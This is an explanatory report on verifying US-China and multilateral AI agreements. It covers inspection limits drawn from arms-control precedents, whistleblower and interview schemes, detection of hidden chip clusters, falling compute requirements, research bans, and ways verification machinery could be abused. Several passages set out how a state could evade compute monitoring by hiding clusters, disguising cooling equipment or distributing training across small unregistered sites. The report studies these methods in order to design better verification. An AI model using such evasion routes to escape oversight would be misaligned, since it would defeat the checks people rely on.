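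The agreement could then restrict each visit. Inspectors of nuclear, chemical and missile sites have already worked under similar limits.

| Limit | How it could work at a data center | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Inspectors may enter only the data centers on an agreed list | The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty listed the sites open to inspection |
| Quotas | Each side may make a fixed number of visits a year | The INF Treaty allowed 20 a year at first |
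| Managed access | The host covers screens and customers' names while inspectors count chips | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets hosts cover equipment and log off computers |
| Mixed teams | Inspectors from several countries work together, alongside the host's own regulators | International nuclear inspectors work with Chinese agencies in China |
| Sealed equipment | Meters stay in the building, and inspectors read them while the owner watches | Nuclear inspectors use cameras that show signs of tampering |
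| Narrow questions | Inspectors report only whether the chips, seals and cables match the declaration | A sensor at a Soviet factory showed only whether a missile was of the banned type |

Baker and colleagues add a safeguard for the owner, who could open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions. Inspectors could also visit a data center during construction, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities, to check for secret rooms. Mixed teams have a precedent in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already conducts treaty inspections there alongside two Chinese government bodies.

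American negotiators first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that American policymakers eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The final treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.

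The United States also settled for access to a single Soviet missile factory. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A sensor could tell them apart as they left the factory without revealing the SS-25's technical details. Negotiators accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

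Broader inspection rights can be harder to use. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no government has ever demanded one. The threat may still deter some cheats, but nobody knows how well such an inspection would work.

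A small inspection quota gives limited assurance by itself. Suppose a country declares 40 large data centers and breaks the rules at one. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits a year would give them a 17.5% chance of visiting that site, and three would give them 7.5%. Over five years, the chances would rise to about 62% and 32%. A quota is much more effective when inspectors can use taps or informants to decide where to look.

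### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks became a dispute over this kind of quota. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

The nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962. That October, the Cuban missile crisis made both superpowers eager to ease tensions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on December 19 that he no longer opposed all inspections and would accept two or three a year. The United States reduced its demand to ten and then, by February 1963, to seven.

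In April, the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to Moscow. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. That was about 1.3 a year more than Khrushchev's highest figure, but he had already hinted that he might withdraw his own offer.

The American figure reflected more than scientific need. Officials argued that the Soviet Union could conceal underground explosions of less than five kilotons, but The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that advances in seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted. Members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley concludes that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a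 government should accept. The 1963 treaty avoided the question by leaving out underground tests. The talks show that a quota can limit inspectors' access without resolving how much access they need.

### When reassurance creates danger

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because states worry that inspectors looking for cheating might also find weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Fear of cheating alone does not explain it, they say, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

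In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to find out. If the second state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. *G* is how much more a cheat gets by succeeding than by being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because later gains count for less. The left-hand side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right-hand side is what it expects to win.

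Suppose λ is 10%, *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The deal can then hold only if τ is at least one-third. If spies and satellites detect too little, inspections can raise τ. But inspections may also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war, possibly so much that it would do better to take the information and break the deal. In some cases, no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

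Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed Iraq's weapons programs but also protected Saddam himself. The United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked inspectors to protect the regime, and that American officials wrongly took this as evidence of hidden weapons. The misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

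Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and only inspectors could check them. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

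AI data centers are so large that they are as conspicuous as battleships, but their chips can do civilian or military work, as the aircraft factories of the 1930s could. Daley draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to contrast missile silos, which satellites can count, with fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI computing somewhere between the two.

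Coe and Vaynman's three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. But their theory does not rule out AI agreements, because it implies that inspections are acceptable when they expose little of military value, as in the INF Treaty.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley adds that the problems of verification make one another worse. If a laboratory sends a signed report each month confirming that it stayed below the agreed limit, one report reveals almost nothing, but several years of reports might reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments and when its chips break down. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power readings and job advertisements, and could later search the same records with better AI.

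A government that feared inspectors would spy on it would hand over less data, and the other side would have more doubts about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Better analysis software would not necessarily help, because software that detects more violations can also infer more secrets.

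Domestic politics makes this worse. In the test-ban debate, some experts warned that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a ban thought this possibility ruled it out, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do and how serious the consequences would be for a country that was caught. Daley expects the same arguments over how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly.

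He still thinks limited monitoring may be worthwhile if each government wants warning of what the other is doing. He recommends testing how much each device leaks after repeated use, limiting how long verifiers keep data, and giving the inspected side evidence of how they handled it. He also wants scientists from both countries to test the equipment together before governments harden their positions. The experts who did this for nuclear testing took two decades, which he considers too slow for AI.

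Daley does not try to measure how strong this cycle would be. The INF talks suggest it can also run in reverse. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the US government decided it could accept less access. Both governments lowered their demands, and a treaty that had looked impossible in 1983 was ready in 1987.

### What cryptography changes

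Supporters reply that inspectors once had to see a secret to learn whether it broke the rules, but that computers can now check this without revealing the secret. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that such private computation would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise τ without giving the inspecting side a military advantage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. That would require private and secure ways to inspect hardware, and an early, incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly.

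This reply is convincing for a single check of a measurable quantity. If two governments wanted to know only whether a declared training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, a sealed device could show them that and little else, much as the sensor at the missile factory did.

The claim that inspectors can be held to agreed limits is less convincing for a whole agreement. Even perfect proofs would not hide when they were sent, how many there were, or where the data centers are. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what its contents reveal, but it cannot determine how much doubt Washington or Beijing should tolerate. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole system against a hostile state.

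Whether inspectors can be held to agreed limits also depends on what the rule covers. The missile sensor worked because the two missiles were physically different, but no instrument can measure what an AI model will do. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Cryptography would also do little to limit what inspectors learn at suspected secret sites, because they would have to see what was there.

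The agreed limits would be hardest to keep after a suspicious result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then concentrate its checks on the site or people concerned. If that failed, the parties could let more people examine the company's declarations, and eventually let the verifier read its code. In an extreme case, the verifier might demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation. As with false alarms in Cankaya's scheme, an innocent company might have to give up secrets to clear itself.

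### Asking the people who do the work

Whistleblower programs need no new technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections as a verification mechanism, and Baker and colleagues consider formal programs ready to implement. Many people work on a large AI model. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out many of the builders, suppliers and maintenance workers who might notice an undeclared cluster.

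If 50 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 64%. With ten people it would be 18%, and a careful government would choose the ten it trusted most. Companies may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of their research. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require AI systems that do engineering work to report violations too. Someone would have to remove this behavior before any cheating, and that person might report it.

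An employee whose phone and computer are under surveillance cannot safely contact an inspector. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier guard an office near the company, and would require the company to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. An employee could use a computer there to read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether they were false. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but neither could see the screen.

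The two sides would also agree on which questions the verifier could ask, and employees could tell the company if the verifier pressed for trade secrets. But a private room where foreign officials regularly meet AI researchers would be an excellent place to recruit spies, so Khrushchev's objection would apply too.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewards. According to Scher, it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Large rewards may encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only if other evidence confirmed the report.

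### Interviews and lie detection

Unlike whistleblowers, interviewees may have no choice about speaking. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Under an AI agreement, researchers might have to answer questions about conduct that could send them to prison. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would offer some protection against a foreign inspector, but little against the researcher's government if it had ordered the violation, since it would hear the answers.

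Scher also proposes research into lie detection, which inspectors could use on researchers and officials likely to know about secret projects. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, though Scher notes that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

Weak signals would mostly point to innocent people, because liars would be rare. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 researchers, five of whom are hiding a violation, with a test that flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag four liars and about 100 honest researchers. If inspectors then searched the homes or messages of everyone flagged, about 96% of those searched would have done nothing wrong.

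A more accurate detector would spare most of them but create a greater danger, because a government could use it to question anyone about their politics, religion or sources. For this reason, Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would remain a powerful surveillance tool long after any AI agreement had ended.

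Scher's proposals go well beyond interviews because he wants to verify limits on AI research as well as on computing. He cites an analysis that found about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, too few for inspectors to find reliably. His 28 mechanisms therefore include resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, review of papers before publication, sting operations and international search warrants. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do relevant research, far fewer than the whole population.

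Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression and excessive surveillance, and considers whistleblower programs among the least invasive options. His list also shows how much the scope of an agreement matters, because inspectors can check a limit on large data centers mostly by examining machines but have to watch people to check a limit on research.

### What American and Chinese researchers agree on

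On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by a US-Chinese group of 12 authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

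The record of each approach supports caution. Human oversight is the most mature approach because states have relied on inspectors and interviews in nuclear and chemical treaties, though not yet in one about AI. Proofs of training are still at the laboratory stage, and infrastructure ranges from chips already on sale to designs that exist only on paper.

The paper is encouraging because Cankaya's workshop had found almost nobody in China working on treaty verification. Official talks are at an earlier stage. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to keep discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By late November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was describing a formal dialogue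 and an emergency communication channel. A notification system depends on each government to report its own incidents, so neither would have to admit an inspector.

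## Whether hidden chips can be found without watching everyone

Verifiers can use zero-knowledge proofs, network taps or inspectors' seals to check a machine only after it has been declared or discovered. A government determined to break an agreement could leave a cluster undeclared, and other governments would then have to search for it. That search would intrude more on ordinary life if they needed to find smaller clusters.

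### Registers, factories and searches

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains one of the most detailed plans for such a search. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, listing the chips' location, number and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

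Officials would compare the register with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, and follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for the world's AI chips. These rules would burden companies much more than citizens, because the draft would not make people register single chips and few individuals own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

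Records would still leave gaps. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, and one percent of those would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

To find such a cluster, investigators would have to look for the building or people who knew about it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need. Some need little or none from the suspected country, some need its approval, and others need new rules on hardware. These categories don't measure how much a method intrudes on ordinary people.

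| Method | What investigators would examine | Effect on ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and factory records | Production, sales and shipments of AI chips | Very little, unless they own expensive AI chips |
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, substations and waste heat | Very little |
| Electricity records | Customers with a large, steady demand | Little for clusters of 10,000 chips, but more if the search extends to ordinary businesses |
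| Interviews and whistleblowers | Researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers | Little outside the industry |
| Intelligence work | Informants, intercepted communications and smuggling networks | Hard to know, because agencies work in secret |
| Inspections of suspected sites | One building, and the people and vehicles leaving it | Serious for anyone at the site, but confined to it |

The draft would allow up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country every year, and the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious.

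A government has many ways to find a private company's hidden cluster, such as demanding sales records and sending the police. It is much harder for one government to find a cluster that another has hidden, since the government hiding it controls its own police and may control the electricity records too. Scher acknowledged that the United States and China might each secretly keep some chips while promising to collect the rest. Mass surveillance would do little to solve this problem, because even if China monitored every computer in the country, the United States would still depend on China to report what it had found.

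### The smallest cluster that investigators could find

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates how small a cluster could be before enforcement broke down. It sorts the measures in eight proposals by task: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. The first two tasks become only somewhat harder as clusters shrink, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips becomes far harder, so this task determines when an agreement stops being enforceable.

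A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. It would probably need cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual from above. A cluster of 1,000 could use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 would fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

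Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate. But a 100-chip cluster would not stand out by its power use among the millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States.

In their summary of the paper, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that a pause "seems enforceable" as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

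The estimate depends heavily on one test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner who was trying to hide could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult.

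### How much training a hidden cluster could do

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed, the rate used in the earlier compute accounting example, would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. MIRI's draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about seven hours. New training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

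| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Draft's target for registering clusters above this size | What might give the site away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Its size and power supply |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Its cooling equipment, unless the owner disguises it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Perhaps its steady power use |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Day 100 | Sales records or an informant |
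| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | Sales records or an informant |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, such as 1.2 days for 10,000 chips and two years for 16. They assume the chips run at 50% of full speed and use less precise numbers, which speeds up the calculations.

Investigators working from outside could miss hidden clusters much larger than a cheat would need to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft. About 80 chips could reach it in a year, and 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. If 10,000 chips is the smallest hidden cluster that satellites can reliably find, they can help enforce a limit of about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher than MIRI's.

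Scher and colleagues would enforce the lower limit through compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. They say it is unclear how easily investigators could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and that finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. But these methods mostly involve companies and their staff, so for now even MIRI's strict limit would not require governments to monitor the general public.

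### How fast the requirement is falling

That would change if a handful of chips could train a dangerous model. In 2023, Matthew Barnett based his warning about ever smaller users partly on progress in image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, all about 3-fold to 4-fold a year.

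Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, including gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher compared models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. His results for individual levels of ability ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a reader objected that this wide spread made the method unreliable. Scher agreed the exact figure was uncertain but thought the true rate was probably well above 3-fold.

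The rate makes an enormous difference to how long an agreement could leave small users alone.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a task for 10,000 chips needs only 100 | Time until it needs one |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

These figures support the critics' case, but a pause might slow the decline. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. A commenter on Scher's post pointed out that a cheap model may therefore depend on a far more expensive one. If nobody could train the larger model, reaching a new level of ability might remain costly.

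Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that frontier developers had become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those training smaller models had gained far less. It concludes that limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In that model, halving compute growth also halves the rate at which the length of tasks AI can complete grows.

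This is evidence against Barnett's view that a shortage of compute would not slow research much. However, Epoch AI notes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about runs of 10^23. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their companies were building larger clusters. Under a cap, they might look harder for methods suited to small runs.

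Cheats could also split a training run among many sites, as Scher and Thiergart expected. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer whose sites were all too small to require registration under MIRI's draft. Many companies could afford to exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit this way, but reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost billions of dollars because larger networks waste more of their computing. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, encouraging whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. MIRI's draft now includes a memory limit. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect large runs within a decade.

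Further countermeasures would reach beyond the AI industry. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI suggests that governments could monitor smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. To find a few suspicious customers, providers would probably have to analyze traffic from many innocent ones, including people who own no AI chips, even if they never read any messages.

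### Stopping early and controlling supply

Supporters of a ban reply that waiting would make surveillance worse. Peter Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to control even small clusters that could run it. A government could not prove that it had deleted every copy, since the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A ban imposed before such a model existed could focus on training and leave most small users alone.

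This is a strong argument for acting before a dangerous model exists, but the compute needed to train one is still falling. Scher and colleagues chose the 10^24 FLOP limit partly because they did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. Epoch AI's best guess is that a training run of 10^24 FLOP can now produce a model that would have taken more than ten times as much compute in mid-2025. The coalition could lower its limit, but it would then have to find smaller clusters.

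Controlling the supply of chips would help more. If no new chips could reach unmonitored sites, investigators would mainly need to search for hidden ones at the start of the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret cluster would gradually lose its value. Inspectors at chip factories could monitor the supply without looking at anyone's home computer.

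But supply controls would be much less useful if a dangerous model needed very little computing. Peter Barnett concedes that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only specialized AI chips, not the graphics chips in personal computers.

### Restricting research

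MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Peter Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some limits on research. In the 2026 version of the treaty paper, Scher and colleagues argue that if the compute requirement keeps falling threefold a year, ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They therefore accept the critics' premise that policing would have to reach ever smaller users if research continued, and propose restricting research to prevent this.

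The draft would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on distributing training across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It would allow research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Some restricted work could continue under supervision, but the rest would be illegal. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research.

Inspectors could check part of this ban by looking at machines. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be limited to techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But a researcher who developed an algorithm on eight chips would not need to register the cluster or declare the run, and checking the chips could not rule out such research.

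Governments would have to watch people to enforce the rest, using the kinds of interviews and resident auditors Scher has proposed. Under the draft, each country would also create an agency to stay in contact with researchers in related fields and punish violations, and the United States and China would track where researchers worked. In his talk, Scher called banning AI research "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict research on weapons. He considered verifying the ban one of the weakest parts of the plan.

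Scher's main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same constitutional question, which Scher thinks is still open.

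Surveillance of this kind would affect far fewer people than cameras in every home would. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could start by watching the company staff, but they would have reason to include more of the others if useful research came to need less computing and expertise.

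Interviews would become less useful as AI systems took over the research. Scher said that inspectors would then have to find out whether anyone was using AI models for forbidden research, which he considered a much harder problem. Counting chips and questioning a few thousand specialists would no longer be enough, and inspectors would need some way to check what people were asking AI models to do.

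## Whether the machinery could be abused, and what critics made of it

A verifier could abuse its position even if it protected every company's secrets and every user's messages. Sealed records and zero-knowledge proofs limit what it can learn, but people still decide which rules it checks, who can switch off a chip, and who appoints the inspectors.

### Widening the rules

Baker and colleagues point out that much of verification is the same whatever the rule. The verifier must establish which models, data and code a company used, and then run the agreed tests on them. The testing equipment could therefore be "rule-agnostic". Governments could add a political test as easily as a better safety test, without replacing the hardware.

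Baker and colleagues give a wide range of examples of possible rules. Some would require tests for dangerous abilities or restrict military models. Another would require widely used models to promote norms such as individual rights and truthfulness, perhaps by filtering what users ask. Such a rule might protect citizens' rights, but somebody would have to decide what is true.

Suppose an agreement requires every chatbot to run a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and the chips attest that they have loaded it. A few years later, the member governments approve a new version that also blocks advice on organizing protests. The chips load the new filter, report its fingerprint and pass every check. The governments have now used the system to censor people, even though no official has read a message and nobody has broken any encryption.

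Secret tests would make such changes harder to notice. A verifier may want to hide its test questions so the prover cannot prepare for them, but then the prover cannot see what the verifier is looking for. Baker and colleagues answer that both sides could approve a program that restricts the tests and releases only a pass or fail result. Alternatively, the verifier could reveal more of its tests and accept a greater risk of cheating.

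Limiting how much information leaves the system protects companies better than it protects individuals. A pass-or-fail result conveys one bit. A thousand such results would reveal almost nothing about a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but a single one could reveal whether a particular person had criticized the government.

An agreement might also encourage governments to watch their own citizens more closely. To assign blame for a violation, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier expect cloud companies and host governments to notice it before foreign inspectors do. The verifier could then treat a failure to report it as a sign of complicity. This is a sensible way to expose state-backed cheating, but it gives every government an official reason to monitor what customers do in its data centers.

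Fixing the scope of the checks is the main safeguard against such abuse. But Baker and colleagues expect policymakers to update the compute threshold over time, and a permanent one would gradually stop working as dangerous models came to need less compute. One compromise would be to let officials adjust the threshold within set bounds but require every member's legislature to approve any new kind of rule.

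### Using shut-off features as leverage

Under some hardware proposals, chips would stop working unless an issuer renewed their licenses. The issuer could withhold renewal during an unrelated dispute, for example over tariffs or a border. The threat alone might be enough to coerce a country whose hospitals and banks depended on the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose requiring approval by several parties as a guardrail. Whether this would protect the chips' owner depends on what the chips do when the parties disagree. If the chips keep running until the parties vote to stop them, one hostile government cannot shut them down alone. But if the chips stop unless the parties vote to renew their licenses, any government whose signature is required can shut them down by refusing to sign.

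Suppose five governments share control of the licenses, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing to sign for political reasons in a given year. If all five must sign, the chance of a shutdown that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If any three signatures are enough, a shutdown requires at least three refusals, and the chance falls to about 0.9%. But real governments do not act independently. If three of the five belonged to one alliance, they could deny licenses to their rivals while still granting them to their friends.

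The milder design, in which the prover issues its own licenses, would avoid this danger.

Keeping verification separate from enforcement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, would limit what inspectors could order, but governments could still use the inspectors' findings as they chose. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes, and note that knowing where the clusters are could help governments enforce the rules. A government could also use those locations against another member in an unrelated dispute.

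### Capturing the verifying body

Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organizations should carry out the checks. Nuclear arms control offers two models. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many countries on behalf of all its members. Direct inspection involves no neutral body that a country could capture, but each side's inspectors answer only to their own government. A neutral body could answer to more people, but a powerful member might infiltrate it, as the CIA did with the inspection teams in Iraq.

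Companies could also gain too much influence over the people who check them. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. Close access would help evaluators notice problems that a sealed device would miss. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may start to share its outlook, and may hesitate to publish a finding if they could lose their access as a result.

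Evaluators with an employee's access could also check far more than one rule. Amodei wants them to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how a company trains its models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve themselves without human help. The embedded evaluators would be the obvious people to check that limit. This might be a good use of their access, but it shows how easily a verifier's job can expand.

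Who sets the limit matters as much as who checks it. On September 17, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could help the leading company keep its lead.

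Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of laboratories and national governments. It would be harder for one company or country to control, and could refuse to extend the checks to ordinary users. But it would still depend on specialists to explain what the equipment did and on governments to carry out its decisions.

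### How far the guardrails have been tested

| Guardrail | Abuse it should prevent | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several parties | One government changes the rules or shuts off chips alone | Design on paper for AI hardware |
| Open designs | A manufacturer or verifier adds a secret function | Commercial use in some small security chips, but not between rival states |
| Fixed scope | Officials extend the checks to new sites or smaller users | Use in arms treaties, such as the list of sites in the INF Treaty, but not in one about AI |
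| Verification apart from enforcement | Inspectors punish a country themselves | Decades of use in nuclear inspections, but not for AI |

Institutional guardrails therefore have a longer record than those that depend on new hardware. But nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of unusual sites, and their equipment cannot switch off a country's power stations, so their record is weaker evidence about a system that could control chips used throughout an economy.

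The British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined did not test whether a verifier could resist a government that wanted to misuse the system. Baker and colleagues call for companies and intelligence agencies to attack proposed verification systems before anyone relies on them. Most such exercises would presumably test whether a prover could cheat. It would also be useful to give a team the verifier's ordinary powers and see whether it could check for something outside the agreement without the other parties noticing.

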